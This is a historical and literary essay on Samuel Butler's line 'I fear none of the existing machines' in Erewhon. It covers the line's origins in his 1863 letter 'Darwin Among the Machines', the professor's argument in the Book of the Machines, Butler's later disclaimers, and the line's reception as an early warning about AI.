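# "I fear none of the existing machines": Samuel Butler's line in Erewhon and its use as a warning about AI

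## From a newspaper letter to a novel, 1863 to 1872

Chapter XXIII of *Erewhon*, a satirical novel that the English writer Samuel Butler published in 1872, contains the sentence "I fear none of the existing machines; what I fear is the extraordinary rapidity ..." People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) now quote the line as an early form of the argument that the danger of AI lies in what it is becoming, however harmless present systems may be.

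The line comes from a fictional professor in the imaginary country of Erewhon. He wrote the Book of the Machines, a treatise against machinery that makes up most of chapters XXIII to XXV of *Erewhon*. The novel's narrator, an English traveller, translates the treatise from Erewhonian. He admits that he has put in English names and ideas where he found translation impossible, and partway through chapter XXIII he gives up on a stretch because he cannot follow it.

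The professor is also repeating himself in this line, which he introduces with "I would repeat that". Two paragraphs earlier, he asks readers not to think of him as "living in fear of any actually existing machine", since probably no known machine is more than "a prototype of future mechanical life". Directly after the line, he adds that no class of beings has ever moved forward so fast, and asks whether people should not watch that movement jealously and check it "while we can still check it".

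The title is an anagram of "nowhere", and St John's College, Cambridge, places the book among utopian satires in *Erewhon (1872)*. The narrator crosses a mountain range from a colony of sheep farmers and finds a people who punish illness as a crime and treat embezzlement as an illness, calling in a "straightener" instead of a doctor. Their respectable citizens attend Musical Banks, Butler's caricature of the churches, where they collect a currency that hardly anyone uses in business. They have almost no modern machinery. A professor's book once persuaded them to destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years and to forbid new ones, so the narrator's watch gets him into trouble when he arrives. In *The New Gulliver* (April 1872), The Spectator's reviewer thought that nobody had written anything abler of its kind since Swift.

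Butler (1835–1902) knew the sheep country at first hand. He was a clergyman's son and a Cambridge graduate who could not in conscience be ordained. He wanted to study art, but his father objected strongly, and in October 1859 Butler sailed for New Zealand. By late 1860, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about self-reproducing machines, he had set up a sheep run called Mesopotamia some 90 miles from Christchurch. Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* came out during Butler's voyage. Butler read it in 1860 or 1861 and became, in his words, one of Darwin's "many enthusiastic admirers".

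In late 1862 Butler published a dialogue about Darwin's theory in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. Darwin seems to have come across it. In *Samuel Butler's lost dialogue*, Henry Festing Jones (1912) printed a note in which Darwin offers an English editor a dialogue on species from a New Zealand paper. Darwin did not know the writer, but he praised the dialogue's "clear and accurate" view of his theory. Jones, then preparing a memoir of Butler, thought it unlikely that there had been two such dialogues. By the middle of 1863, then, Butler admired the theory and probably understood it well.

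### The letter of June 1863

Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* appeared in The Press on 13 June 1863 as a letter to the editor. He signed it "Cellarius", a latinised form of his name (J. B. Primrose, *Butler and Mesopotamia*, 1960).

Butler begins with the lever, the wedge, the inclined plane, the screw and the pulley, which he calls the earliest types of "mechanical life", and traces them all back to the lever. He then compares the lever with the machinery of the Great Eastern, the largest steamship of the day. He is "almost awestruck" by how far machines have developed, especially because plants and animals have advanced so slowly in comparison, and he asks where this movement is heading.

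Butler begins his answer by saying that the vegetable kingdom developed slowly from the mineral, the animal kingdom came after the vegetable, and a mechanical kingdom has now sprung up within a few ages. He adds that people have so far seen only what a later time will call "the antediluvian prototypes of the race". Antediluvian means from before the Flood, so Butler is asking his readers to look at a steam engine as they would a fossil.

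He then applies Darwin's theory to machines in some detail, with usefulness to man taking the place of natural selection. He says that machines even have rudimentary organs, and in a footnote he gives the example of the little knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe. The knob was once broad and flat, so that the smoker could rest the pipe on a table without marking it, and has since shrunk to a remnant. Butler adds that such remnants are rarer in machines than in animals because human selection acts more promptly than natural selection. The example is a joke, but the remark about promptness is the closest he comes in the letter to explaining why machines change so quickly.

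Butler next argues that machines have often shrunk as they improved, just as some of the lowest vertebrates were far larger than their descendants. His example is the watch, which developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day replace clocks altogether, leaving them as extinct as the early saurians.

Butler then asks which creature will follow man as ruler of the earth, and answers that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". Every day people give machines more of a "self-regulating, self-acting power", which will serve them as intellect has served humans. In time, he predicts, humans will be the inferior race, in morals as well as in power, because the machines will have no jealousy, avarice or guilty conscience.

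Butler predicts that humans will survive as domestic animals. Man will be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and will probably be better off than in his present wild state. Butler expects the machines to treat people kindly because they will need human servants to feed them, repair them, bury their dead and help them reproduce. If mankind disappeared, the machines would fare as badly as the people of Great Britain would if every other animal in the country died and foreign trade stopped.

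Butler says the argument holds only as long as machines depend on people. They need people to reproduce until they have reproductive organs of their own, which he allows "may be ultimately developed", since people want them to be. Machinery already helps to make machinery, though the days of "flirtation, courtship, and matrimony" between steam engines seem to him very remote.

At the end of the letter, Butler argues that the machines gain ground every day and that more men spend their lives tending them, so their supremacy is only a matter of time. He thinks "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed against them", with no machine of any sort spared. If this is impossible, he says, then "the mischief is already done" and human servitude has begun. The conclusion is odd, because Butler also predicts that the machines will be kind masters and that the human stock will improve, and he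 does not try to reconcile these predictions with his call for war.

### What the letter lacks

The letter contains two of the line's ideas, but not the line itself. Butler contrasts the "gigantic strides" of machinery with the slow progress of living things, and he describes the machines of the day as mere prototypes. He does not use the word "rapidity", and his only mention of fear is the word "fearful", which he applies to the loss of human life in his example about Great Britain.

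In his 1863 letter, Butler does not concede that existing machines are harmless. He describes men whom the machines already hold "bound down as slaves", and he wants every machine destroyed. The professor in *Erewhon* would destroy only "the more advanced of the machines" in use. He admits that these are "in themselves harmless", but he wants them destroyed because of what they will turn into. The modern use of the line depends on his admission that existing machines are harmless.

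Butler carried the passage about the watch and the clocks from the letter into the novel with small changes; the "earlier saurians", for example, became "ichthyosauri". He added the professor's line about the existing machines after the watch, where the letter goes straight to the question of man's successor.

Readers often confuse the 1863 letter with *Erewhon*. John Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise of...* states that Butler later included the letter in the novel as the chapter on the Book of the Machines. Butler did reuse the idea and some paragraphs, but a reader who takes the statement literally will date the line nine years too early. In the opposite mistake, a passage in which the machines rule people "with a rod of iron" circulates online under the letter's title and date, although the letter contains no such words.

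The Press, which first printed Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, reprinted it inaccurately in December 1935. The reprint left out the whole passage on humans creating their successors. It also reversed the meaning of an earlier sentence. Butler had written that we shall find it "impossible to refrain" from asking where the movement will end, but in the reprint he writes that we shall refrain. Butler's *Note-Books* has both passages intact.

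### The rewriting

Butler sold his sheep run and returned to England in 1864 to study painting. The main source for what he did next with the letter is his August 1901 preface to a revised edition of the novel, reprinted in the Shrewsbury edition of Butler's *Erewhon, or Over the Range* (1923). In 1865 he "rewrote and enlarged" the letter for The Reasoner, a London paper published by G. J. Holyoake, where it appeared on 1 July as "The Mechanical Creation". He then rewrote and enlarged it again into the form it has in the first edition of *Erewhon*.

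Butler thus added the line after June 1863, in one of these two rewritings. Checking the 1865 essay, which is in volume 1 of the Shrewsbury edition, would show which one. Until that is done, there is not enough evidence to date the line to 1865.

Butler recalled that before 1870 he had written only four separate papers for the novel: on machines, the world of the unborn, the Musical Banks, and the trial of a man for having consumption. In the autumn of 1870 a friend suggested that he add to them and join them into a book. He worked on the manuscript only on Sundays. Chapman and Hall rejected it in 1871, but Trübner accepted it early in 1872 and published it anonymously in the last days of March. The first edition sold out in about three weeks. Butler later said that *Erewhon* had no central idea, and the Book of the Machines does read like an essay with a story built around it.

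In his preface, Butler also remembered a "second article" on machines, which appeared in The Press "shortly after the first" and looked at them from a different point of view, but he had no copy. In his introduction to the Shrewsbury edition, Jones identifies it as "Lucubratio Ebria", an essay that treats machines as additions to the human body. But The Press printed that essay on 29 July 1865, more than two years after the first article, and Jones himself had established that Butler sent it from London.

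Another candidate, "From Our Mad Correspondent", fits the date much better. It is a letter in The Press of 15 September 1863, and the editor pointed to it when Primrose asked in December 1960 whether anyone had searched the paper's files for the missing piece. Joseph Jones, a professor who had just published a book on Butler's New Zealand years, thought it very likely that Butler wrote it.

Butler's description of the contents still favours "Lucubratio Ebria". He says that the article led him to the theory of his later book *Life and Habit* and that he based a few particular pages of the novel on it. He could easily have misdated it by two years, since he was writing more than thirty years later and his memory for this period was poor. In the same year, 1901, he dated a letter from Darwin to 1864 that belongs to 1865. The uncertainty does not affect the line, which is in chapter XXIII, because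 the pages he names come at the end of chapter XXV.

### Which words are Butler's, and from when

The familiar wording of the line is the one in the revised edition of 1901. Butler says that he went through the whole book for that edition to remove "literary inelegancies", finding more of them than he had expected, and that he added about sixty pages to secure a new copyright. He had already changed the text twice in 1872, for the second edition in June and again, very slightly, before the printers cast the plates used for nearly thirty years. The Shrewsbury edition follows the 1901 text but corrects a few errors.

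Most online copies do the same, however they are labelled. Bielefeld University's file of *Erewhon* is described as the "1872 published version", but it begins with a notice from Project Gutenberg, the free e-book library, identifying the text as the revised edition, as printed in 1910. The file also includes the preface of August 1901, and no copy that contains that preface can be the text of 1872.

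The sentence probably changed little between 1872 and 1901. The machine chapters were among the parts that Butler had rewritten repeatedly, and in 1901 he was "still fairly well satisfied" with them. The Spectator's reviewer, who had the first edition, summarised the professor's case as one about machinery "improving so much more rapidly than man", so the argument from speed was certainly there in the spring of 1872. But the reviewer did not quote the line, and Butler may well have changed a word or two when he revised the book's style. Readers who need the 1872 wording can find it in one of Trübner's printings, such as the Smithsonian Libraries' scanned first edition of Butler's *Erewhon, or, Over the range*. Otherwise, the sentence should be cited as it stood in 1901.

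## What the Book of the Machines argues

The line comes near the end of chapter XXIII, and the professor prepares for it from his first sentence. He argues loosely, doubling back and phrasing many of his claims as questions. Put in order, his argument in the Book of the Machines has seven steps.

1. Consciousness once arose where nobody could have predicted it. Someone who knew no physical science and saw the young earth, a hot ball with a cooling crust, would have said that conscious creatures could never come from it.
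2. A further kind of mind may therefore arise, as different from all present kinds as an animal's is from a vegetable's.
3. Machines may be where it arises. They have little consciousness now, but this is "no security" against their having more later. A mollusc has not much either.
4. Machines change far faster than living things. Conscious beings have existed for some twenty million years, while machines have made great strides in the last thousand, and the world may last another twenty million.
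5. People cannot count on a comparable advance in their own bodies and minds.
6. People depend on machines more and more, so the movement becomes harder to stop.
7. People should therefore check it while they can, and for this purpose they should destroy the more advanced machines in use, harmless as these are.

The professor spends most of chapter XXIII on whether a machine could be conscious, and his best argument is a dilemma. An insect-eating plant closes on a fly but ignores a raindrop, and a potato in a dark cellar sends its shoots towards the window. If people call such behaviour conscious, they must accept that the steam engine has the beginnings of consciousness too. If they call it purely mechanical, then according to the theory of evolution humans descend from things that had no consciousness, and conscious machines could descend from unconscious ones in the same way. The only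 obstacle he admits is that machines seem to lack a reproductive system.

Atmore (2014), in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*, objects that the argument's opening step is scientific heresy, because it denies that nature works the same way at all times. This seems too harsh. The imaginary observer of the young earth is surprised because he knows no science, and the professor later insists that the future follows from the present by fixed laws. The example supports only the conclusion that an ignorant observer's failure to foresee something is weak evidence that it cannot happen, which is all the professor needs to keep open the possibility of conscious machines.

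### The sentences around the line

The professor says he fears no existing machine, and that present machines are to future ones as the early saurians, the ancient reptiles, are to man. This explains how he can be calm about the steam engine while machinery as a whole alarms him. He regards the steam engine as an ancestor that reveals little about the machines that will follow, just as examining an early saurian would have revealed little about man.

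The "rapidity" in the line is fast only by the standards of geology. The professor calls the more highly organised machines creatures of "the last five minutes" in comparison with past time, and he looks ahead twenty thousand or a hundred thousand years. He never predicts that machines will overtake people within his readers' lifetimes.

After the line, the professor argues for watching and checking the machines' advance, and then for destroying the more advanced machines, though they are useful and, by his own account, harmless. Quotations that stop at the line omit this conclusion and make him seem to recommend only vigilance.

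The professor does not consistently treat the existing machines as harmless. In chapter XXIV he asks how many people already live in bondage to the machines and spend their whole lives tending them, a complaint Butler carried over from his 1863 letter. "I fear none of the existing machines" is his most careful statement of his position, and he is often less careful elsewhere.

### His answers to objections

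The professor's critics say that machines exist to serve. They argue that people keep a machine only while it is useful, so machinery must always remain man's inferior. The professor replies that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". Machines cannot struggle with one another as animals do, so people do the struggling for them. Anyone who replaces old machines with better ones prospers, and anyone who doesn't falls behind his competitors. By following their own interests, people breed better machines, whether or not the result is good for mankind. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) describes this as a co-evolution of humans and machines driven by market economics. This is the professor's best causal argument, because it works even if no machine is conscious or hostile.

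Other critics tell him that machines can never come alive because they have no reproductive system. He grants that nobody will see two steam engines with their young playing about the door of the shed. But red clover needs the humble bee to reproduce, he says, and nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. The bee is part of that system, and people are part of the machines' system in the same way. The critics add that machines do not produce their own kind, since machinery makes thimbles but no thimble makes another. He answers that a butterfly does not produce its own kind directly either. It lays an egg, which becomes a caterpillar and then a chrysalis before it becomes a butterfly. A complicated machine, he says, is "a city or society", and each part has its own special breeders.

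The clover example answers the objection by showing that a species can multiply with outside help. But it also weakens the professor's case in a way he does not notice. Clover dies out without bees, and it does not rule them. If people are the bees, they can stop the machines from multiplying for as long as the machines need them.

The professor therefore argues that people will find it hard to stop because they depend on machines. If every machine vanished at once, down to the last knife and rag of clothing, along with all machine-made food and all knowledge of mechanics, he thinks mankind would be extinct in six weeks. So he asks people to destroy only as many machines as they can do without. He expects even this to cause "infinite suffering", because the population has grown with the use of steam, and withdrawing steam suddenly would be like doubling the population without adding any food.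 He thinks the suffering will be worse if people delay.

The professor answers the objection that a steam engine has no will of its own by saying that the engine driver has none either. The driver stops where other people have decided he should and obeys his masters because they give him food and warmth, much as the engine runs because the stoker feeds it. The professor concedes that a machine "shows badly in a dilemma" and copes with fewer emergencies than an animal. But he points to the governor, which lets a steam engine regulate its own power, and asks his readers to imagine a hundred thousand years of such improvements.

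The professor says very little about control. He allows that some people may think man's moral influence will be enough to rule the machines, but answers that it will never be safe to "repose much trust in the moral sense of any machine". This reply shifts from human morals to the morals of machines. To connect the two, he needs a further premise, that people will one day be unable to restrain the machines, which will then have to restrain themselves. In 1935 *A Prophet Among the Machines*, an Evening Post editorial for the centenary of Butler's birth, quoted this passage. It argued that man's moral influence was proving too weak to control mechanisation, and called for an ethical and spiritual remedy. The editorial was concerned with people misusing their machines, whereas the professor is worried about the machines themselves.

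The professor's last opponents accept his forecast and do not mind it. They expect people to live under the machines as horses and dogs live under people, with better food and cheaper clothing, and they think the change will come too gradually to upset anyone. Butler had made much the same prediction in his 1863 letter, but in the novel he attributes it to people the professor despises.

The professor has no argument against the machines. He says he shrinks from the idea that anything could supersede his race as much as he would from the idea that his remotest ancestors were not human. But half of his dilemma about consciousness assumes that humans did have such ancestors, so the feeling that makes him resist the machines would also make him reject the evolutionary theory behind his forecast.

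### Machines as limbs

Chapter XXV, *The Machines—Concluded*, also contains the only serious attempt by an Erewhonian to answer the professor. This writer argues that machines are limbs outside the human body. In this view, a spade lengthens the forearm, a pocket-book holds part of the memory, and a train is a foot that five hundred people may own at once. The writer calls man a "machinate mammal", many of whose limbs lie about loose in various parts of the world.

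Butler first set out this view in 1865 in "Lucubratio Ebria", now in his *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). The title means something like "a drunken night's work", and Butler begins by crediting his inspiration to a late glass of hot whisky and water. In his account, an ape learned to carry a stick, which over millions of years accustomed its descendants to walking upright. They later used it as a weapon and a lever. Their hands let them examine more things, and their minds grew along with their bodies. Bees never learned to add tools to their bodies, so their civilisation seems to stand still. Butler concludes that "a previous correspondent of this paper", who was Butler himself, was mistaken to treat machines as creatures and to expect their triumph over mankind.

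This view undermines the professor's claim that people cannot keep pace. The professor compares fast machines with slow human bodies and finds an alarming gap. If machines are human limbs, every improvement in machinery is an improvement in human powers, and the gap disappears. Atmore takes the rival to be accusing the professor of the category mistake of treating machines and people as separate.

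The rival's view that machines are limbs also has a weakness. A limb does what its owner wants, but the professor's evidence is about engines that oil themselves and regulate their own power. Whether a machine counts as a limb depends on how far somebody directs it, so the rival cannot settle the question by defining machines as limbs.

The two writers also agree that machines have made man what he is, as a contributor to the website Critical Posthumanism pointed out in 2014. The professor even calls man's soul "a machine-made thing", which is hard to reconcile with his wish to destroy the machines and keep mankind as it is.

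The rival, who defends machines, fears that they will make people so equal in strength that competition eases, weaker bodies survive and the human body shrinks to a remnant. Taylor and Dorin present this fear as Butler's own, but in the novel it is the rival's. He also ranks people by the number of limbs they can afford, so that only millionaires have the full set. The Erewhonians rejected his defence of machines but kept his ranking, and centuries later, in a country without steam engines, the narrator hears that his future host is a man of "at least 500,000 horse-power".

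### The ban and the civil war

The professor won the argument. He had asked the Erewhonians to destroy all improvements of the last three hundred years, though he would have preferred five hundred. They settled on 271, which was less than the minimum he had said was needed. They had argued for several years over a kind of mangle, a machine for pressing laundry, which was popular with washerwomen. They finally ruled it dangerous, and 271 years was just long enough to include it. Erewhonian law treats anyone who breaks the ban on new inventions as if he had typhus, which counts there as one of the worst crimes.

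The change caused deep misery, and a reaction against it nearly succeeded. According to the narrator of *Erewhon*, civil war between the machinists and the anti-machinists lasted for many years and halved the population. The anti-machinists won and wiped out all opposition. They wrecked the more complicated machines and burned the engineers' workshops and every treatise on mechanics. During the war, however, they had used every known improvement in weapons, on the advice of the Professors of Inconsistency and Evasion. Competition produced several new weapons even in a war to abolish machines, much as the professor's account of human self-interest would lead one to expect.

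The narrator is vague about dates. In chapter IX he places the professor's book about four hundred years before his visit, and in chapter XXII he places the revolution some five hundred years before his visit. By the time he arrives, only antiquaries care about machines, and they study the surviving pieces in museums. He speaks of the professor's "reasoning, or unreasoning", and makes clear in a footnote that he does not believe the theory. The Erewhonians can never find out whether the machines would have mastered them.

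### Testing the logic

The professor is right that the safety of present machines doesn't assure us that very different later machines will be safe. Inspection tells us about the machine inspected, and the faster machines change, the sooner the findings go out of date. This argument doesn't depend on any analogy or on machines ever becoming conscious.

But the same reasoning doesn't establish that machines will do harm either, because how fast they develop doesn't determine what they become. The professor's own example of progress is the watch, which improved on the clock by getting smaller and threatens nobody. To argue that rapid development is dangerous, he also has to claim that machines are becoming independent of people and that independent machines would act against them. He has some evidence of growing independence in the engines that burn their own fuel and regulate themselves, but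 he supports the claim of conflict with little besides comparisons, such as servant and master or man and dog.

An argument by analogy, as Atmore describes it, uses the known likenesses between two things to infer that they are probably alike in other ways. The inference is only as good as the connection between the known likenesses and the inferred ones, which is weak here. Animals look after themselves because those that didn't left fewer descendants, whereas machines, on the professor's own account, survive by being useful to their owners. Competition between owners could well produce machines that are bad for mankind as a whole, but that is no reason to expect machines to have aims of their own. Butler knew the reasoning was faulty. He told Darwin in a letter of 11 May 1872 that he had wanted to show how easily an ingenious person can defend an absurd proposition.

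When the professor urges people to act "while we can still check it", he assumes that the chance to stop will pass. His points about dependence support only the claim that stopping gets harder the longer people wait, and it may still be possible later. He also wants people to watch the machines closely, although he believes that the servant becomes the master imperceptibly. If he is right, people will not learn from watching when to act. That is a reason to act early, but he cannot say how early, and he gives no grounds for choosing three hundred years over any other figure.

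The proposal to destroy harmless machines also needs a premise about the loss this would cause. Let H be the harm to people if machines supersede them, p the probability of this if people do nothing, q the probability after the destruction, and L the loss from the destruction. The destruction is justified only if (p − q) × H is greater than L. The professor admits that L is enormous. He offers only analogies as evidence for p and does not discuss q, and the opponents who expect to live better under the machines would deny that being superseded would harm people.

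He also never explains why a less drastic measure would not be enough. If the danger lies in what machines are becoming, a ban on new inventions would seem to prevent it, and people could keep the harmless machines they have. He suggests something like this early in chapter XXIII, when he asks whether it is not safer to forbid machines "further progress". To justify destroying existing machines as well, he would have to show that people could not keep to such a ban while the advanced ones were still in use. His account of competition gives some reason to think they could not, since anyone who broke the ban would gain an advantage over his neighbours, but he does not make this argument himself.

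## What Butler said he meant, 1872 to 1901

Some of the first reviewers of *Erewhon* took the machine chapters as mockery of Darwin's theory. Butler complained about these reviewers twice, in May and June 1872, but did not name them. The Spectator's reviewer can't have been one of them, since he never mentions Darwin. He found the point of these chapters less clear than that of the rest, and guessed that the author wanted to discredit "long trains of intellectual reasoning" and to warn that learned institutions could lead a nation into "absurd and ruinous conservatism". Earlier in the review, he lists too much speculation about "the possible developments of what is already in existence" among the follies under attack. If he was right, the professor's line is an example of this folly, because the professor speculates about what existing machines will become.

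The book as a whole puzzled other reviewers. Kerrigan (2011), in *Samuel Butler and the Rhetoric of Development*, reports that the Academy and the Athenaeum found its reversals of English customs inconsistent, and that the British Quarterly Review called the effect disappointing "where it is not unintelligible". Butler's preface to the first edition gave them no guidance beyond how to pronounce the title. He later called The Spectator's review favourable, but in a letter that The Spectator printed as *"Erewhon" and the "Spectator"* (1902) he added that he had "disliked extremely" some passages in it, so his praise does not show that he agreed with the reviewer's guesses.

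### The letter to Darwin and the second preface

Butler explained the machine chapters in a letter to Darwin on 11 May 1872. He described them as working out the "obviously absurd theory" that machines are about to supplant the human race and develop into a higher kind of life. He said he first developed the idea "for mere fun" and "without a particle of serious meaning", but put it into *Erewhon* to show how plausible an absurdity can be made to look. His target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), by his namesake Bishop Joseph Butler. "Mere fun" therefore describes the early drafts, and people who apply the phrase to the novel leave out the satirical purpose that Butler said he added.

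Butler gives three reasons for hiding his target. The book already contained as much religious heterodoxy as it could bear, and he did not dare add more. An explanation would also have made the argument less plausible, and he was counting on its plausibility to win readers over. He also thought the chapters were more amusing without an explanation, because people think harder about a puzzle. He gives the example of advertisers who asked "Who is Griffiths?" The letter's editors identify Griffiths as a safe-maker whose slogan appeared on walls in the 1860s.

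The second reason helps explain why people still find the line persuasive. Butler wanted the professor to sound convincing, so he left out anything that would spoil the effect. The theory he disowns is also cruder than the professor's, since the professor never says that machines are "about to" supplant anybody.

Butler explained his intention publicly in the preface to the second edition, dated 9 June 1872. He denies wanting to reduce Darwin's theory to an absurdity and says that few things would be more distasteful to him than laughing at Darwin. He calls the chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" and is surprised that no reviewer has thought of the book they would seem most naturally aimed at. He still refuses to name it but thinks the hint will be enough. The preface agrees with the letter about Darwin and the bad reasoning, but it omits the remarks about fun and absurdity.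 Butler also says he had felt sure his intention would be missed, so it is odd that he was surprised when everyone missed it.

### Bishop Butler's method

Bishop Butler was answering the Deists, who trusted reason and the study of nature but found the Bible inconsistent and unjust. Kerrigan explains that he replied by pointing to the same difficulties in nature. A Deist might object, for instance, to a God who punishes children for the sins of their fathers. Using the bishop's method, one could answer that children in the natural world also suffer for what their parents did. Anyone who accepts nature as God's work can't reject the Bible on this ground.

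The bishop also used analogy to make new beliefs seem likely. In the first chapter of the Analogy he argues for a life after death. He points out that worms turn into flies, birds break out of the shell into a new world, and a grown man's life is almost as different as possible from his life in the womb. He concludes that since living creatures pass through such different states, it would be in keeping with nature for people to pass into another when they die.

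The professor reasons in both these ways. He argues that a new kind of mind may arise in machines because mind has arisen before, and the bishop's argument for a future life has the same form. He also answers an objection with a parallel from nature, the clover and the bees, as the bishop answered objections to the Bible. Such parallels can show that an objection isn't fatal or that something is conceivable, but the professor treats them as grounds for wrecking a country's machinery. If Butler's account of his purpose is right, the parody is aimed at this leap.

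Atmore also finds a partial parody of natural theology, the attempt to prove God's existence from nature. He thinks the professor's potato example shows how absurd it is to infer a conscious intention from any behaviour that serves a purpose.

Butler assured Darwin that he had meant to ridicule the *Analogy*, not the *Origin*. But according to the notes on Butler's letter, Darwin had quoted the *Analogy* at the front of the second edition of the *Origin*, and Butler shows no sign of having noticed.

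### Whether Darwin took offence

Osborne states that "Darwin was offended" and cites George Dyson's book *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997), but gives no evidence. The letters of May 1872 suggest he was not. Butler had asked Darwin not to trouble to reply, but Darwin did, and Butler was his guest on 19 May, eight days after the apology.

In his next letter to Darwin, *From Samuel Butler 30 May 1872*, Butler thanks the Darwins for a visit he will always remember with pleasure. Most of the letter is about two guineas Darwin had sent to an eighteen-year-old acquaintance of Butler's for drawings of dogs, which Darwin used in *The Expression of the Emotions in Man and Animals*. Butler offers to send the second edition of *Erewhon* and says its preface makes clear he had "intended no villainy by the machines". He also recalls that Darwin, in answering his apology, mentioned having sent for the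 book, so Darwin had probably not read it when the apology arrived.

Darwin's side of the exchange is lost, and he may have been privately annoyed. But he was still writing to Butler in April 1873, about Butler's next book. They quarrelled later in the decade, after Butler had turned against natural selection and begun to accuse Darwin of hiding his debts to earlier evolutionists. Someone who knows about that quarrel could easily date it too early.

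### The view of machines that Butler believed

Butler worked on his writing about the machines, on and off, for about nine years. This proves little about whether he was serious, since a comic writer may also spend years revising a joke. His later accounts of what he was thinking are better evidence.

Kerrigan quotes at length from the account in Butler's *Unconscious Memory* (1880). The *Origin* had left Butler wondering how life began, and whether a living thing might be only a very complicated mechanism. He says that a cat will spring at a clockwork mouse, and that people might be fooled too if the toy could also imitate eating, drinking and washing its face. If being alive is a matter of complexity, he saw no reason why machines should not become complicated enough to count as living. He calls this a hypothesis, which one has to start from "no matter how much one distrusts it", and says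 that it led to his letter of 1863. The professor's claim that machines might come to life therefore reflects a question Butler had seriously considered.

He soon left this hypothesis for the view that machines are limbs. He first set out that view in an article he remembered as a good deal worse than the 1863 letter, but he "believed more" in the article's argument. While writing *Erewhon* in 1870 and 1871, he thought this was the best view of machines. He gave it only a couple of pages in the novel because he had lost his copy of the article and "there was more amusement in the other view".

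This is the most direct evidence of what Butler thought about the professor's fear. As he remembered it, he agreed with the professor's opponent while writing the book, and gave the professor more space partly because the professor was funnier. Butler was looking back over nearly a decade, and he admits that he can't remember exactly what he thought in 1863. But his memory of 1870 and 1871 is definite, and it fits the letter to Darwin.

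Butler recalled in his preface of 1901 that his view of machines as limbs had led him to *Life and Habit* (1877). If machines are limbs, he had reasoned, then limbs may be machines that living things have made for themselves. He used habit to explain why nobody remembers making an arm. *Samuel Butler's Contributions to Biological Philosophy* (Allen, 2023) retells his example of a pianist who has practised a fugue so thoroughly that he can play it while holding a conversation. Butler thought an embryo likewise forms its organs from an unconscious memory of having done so before, in the persons of its ancestors. On this view heredity is a kind of memory, though genetics has since explained it differently.

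In his 1901 preface, Butler wrote that he still believed his theory of heredity to be "quite sound". This lends some support to the view of machines as limbs, from which the theory grew, but none to the professor's fear of machines. Butler also says in the preface that he gave an outline of his own theory to another Erewhonian philosopher, in chapter XXVII. An Erewhonian can therefore speak for him, so being a character in a satire is not enough reason to dismiss the professor.

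Butler could also come to believe an idea he had started as a joke. Allen calls him "a satirist captured by a serious thought" and quotes Butler's admission that when he began writing about the subject of *Life and Habit* he "did not seriously believe in it". He does not seem to have come to fear machines in the same way. Kerrigan finds no sign of hostility to them in the rest of Butler's work.

### What scholars have made of it

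According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, commentators disagree about whether Butler meant to support Darwin's theory or to criticise it. Others see a different target. In a 1975 article, Hans-Peter Breuer connected the Book of the Machines with the argument from design, best known from William Paley's *Natural Theology* (1802). Paley argued that a watch must have had a maker, and that the works of nature, which are just as intricate, must have had one too. Butler does make fun of Paley elsewhere in the novel. A magistrate who finds the narrator's watch looks at it with horror, as if it had designed him and the universe, and the narrator feels "a little piqued with Paley". Kerrigan objects that Butler never named Paley as a target of the machine chapters.

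Breuer also thought that the chapters could damage Darwin whatever Butler intended. In their 1981 edition of *Erewhon*, he and Daniel Howard wrote that by applying evolution to machines, Butler "at least seemed to show" that the theory was more a metaphor than an explanation. Butler's denials don't refute this claim, because it is about the satire's effect. Atmore thinks the novel is less critical of Darwin than people suppose, but he counts Darwin's analogy between natural selection and selection by breeders among its targets.

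Kerrigan doubts that analogy was Butler's target. The writer who answers the professor argues by analogy just as freely, and Butler presents him as the voice of reason. Kerrigan concludes that Butler was attacking the professor's wild conclusions and, more broadly, the self-satisfied rhetoric of people in authority. He is right that Butler can't have been condemning every use of analogy, since Butler later based a theory of heredity on one. But Butler wrote of the "misuse" of analogy, which leaves room for a proper use, so Kerrigan's objection doesn't rule out a parody of Bishop Butler.

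Other readers see the chapters as play. Basil Willey, in a 1960 book on Darwin and Butler, compared the 1863 letter to a card-castle that Butler built to see how high it would go before it fell. Herbert Sussman, a scholar of Victorian literature, also finds the idea whimsical, but suggests that Butler may have had a real interest in living things as mechanisms. The clockwork mouse supports this suggestion. The philosopher Louis Flaccus called the work "a mixture of fun, satire, and thoughtful speculation". This is probably the best short description, as long as "speculation" refers to what life is and whether machines could have it. In his own accounts, Butler treated the call to destroy the machines as part of the fun and satire.

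### How far to trust the disclaimer

The letter of 11 May is not impartial. Butler was writing to a famous man whom he admired and feared he had insulted, so he had good reason to make the chapters sound harmless. Bishop Butler, who had died in 1752, was a convenient target to name, and nobody could check what the novelist had been thinking. The June preface does not independently confirm the letter, because Butler wrote it within a month and for the same purpose. In 1901 he said that he was not particularly proud of the preface, and that an inexperienced writer whose head success has turned "is not to be trusted with a preface".

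Even so, Butler could have cleared himself of mocking Darwin by presenting the theory as a serious extension of Darwin's ideas, which would have been more flattering than calling it absurd. And in 1880, when he was attacking Darwin in print and had no reason to soothe him, he still described the professor's view as the more amusing one and the view of machines as limbs as the one he had believed. His denial that he meant the professor's warning seriously is therefore credible. His statement that he was aiming at the Analogy is less certain. It fits the way the professor argues, but it rests on a letter and a hint that Butler wrote after the reviews appeared.

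## The line as a warning about AI, 1950 to 2026

Until the 1940s, most of the writers who took up Butler's machines were novelists. Taylor and Dorin trace the idea of evolving machines from George Eliot's last book (1879) to American science fiction. They include E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which people who depend on a machine for everything grow physically feeble. Forster acknowledged Butler's influence.

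Computers brought Butler into a debate about machine intelligence. In June 1949 the mathematician Alan Turing told The Times that he saw no reason a machine could not eventually compete with the human intellect on equal terms. Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk, wrote to the paper that even materialists would feel obliged to guard themselves against hostile machines, as Butler's Erewhonians had.

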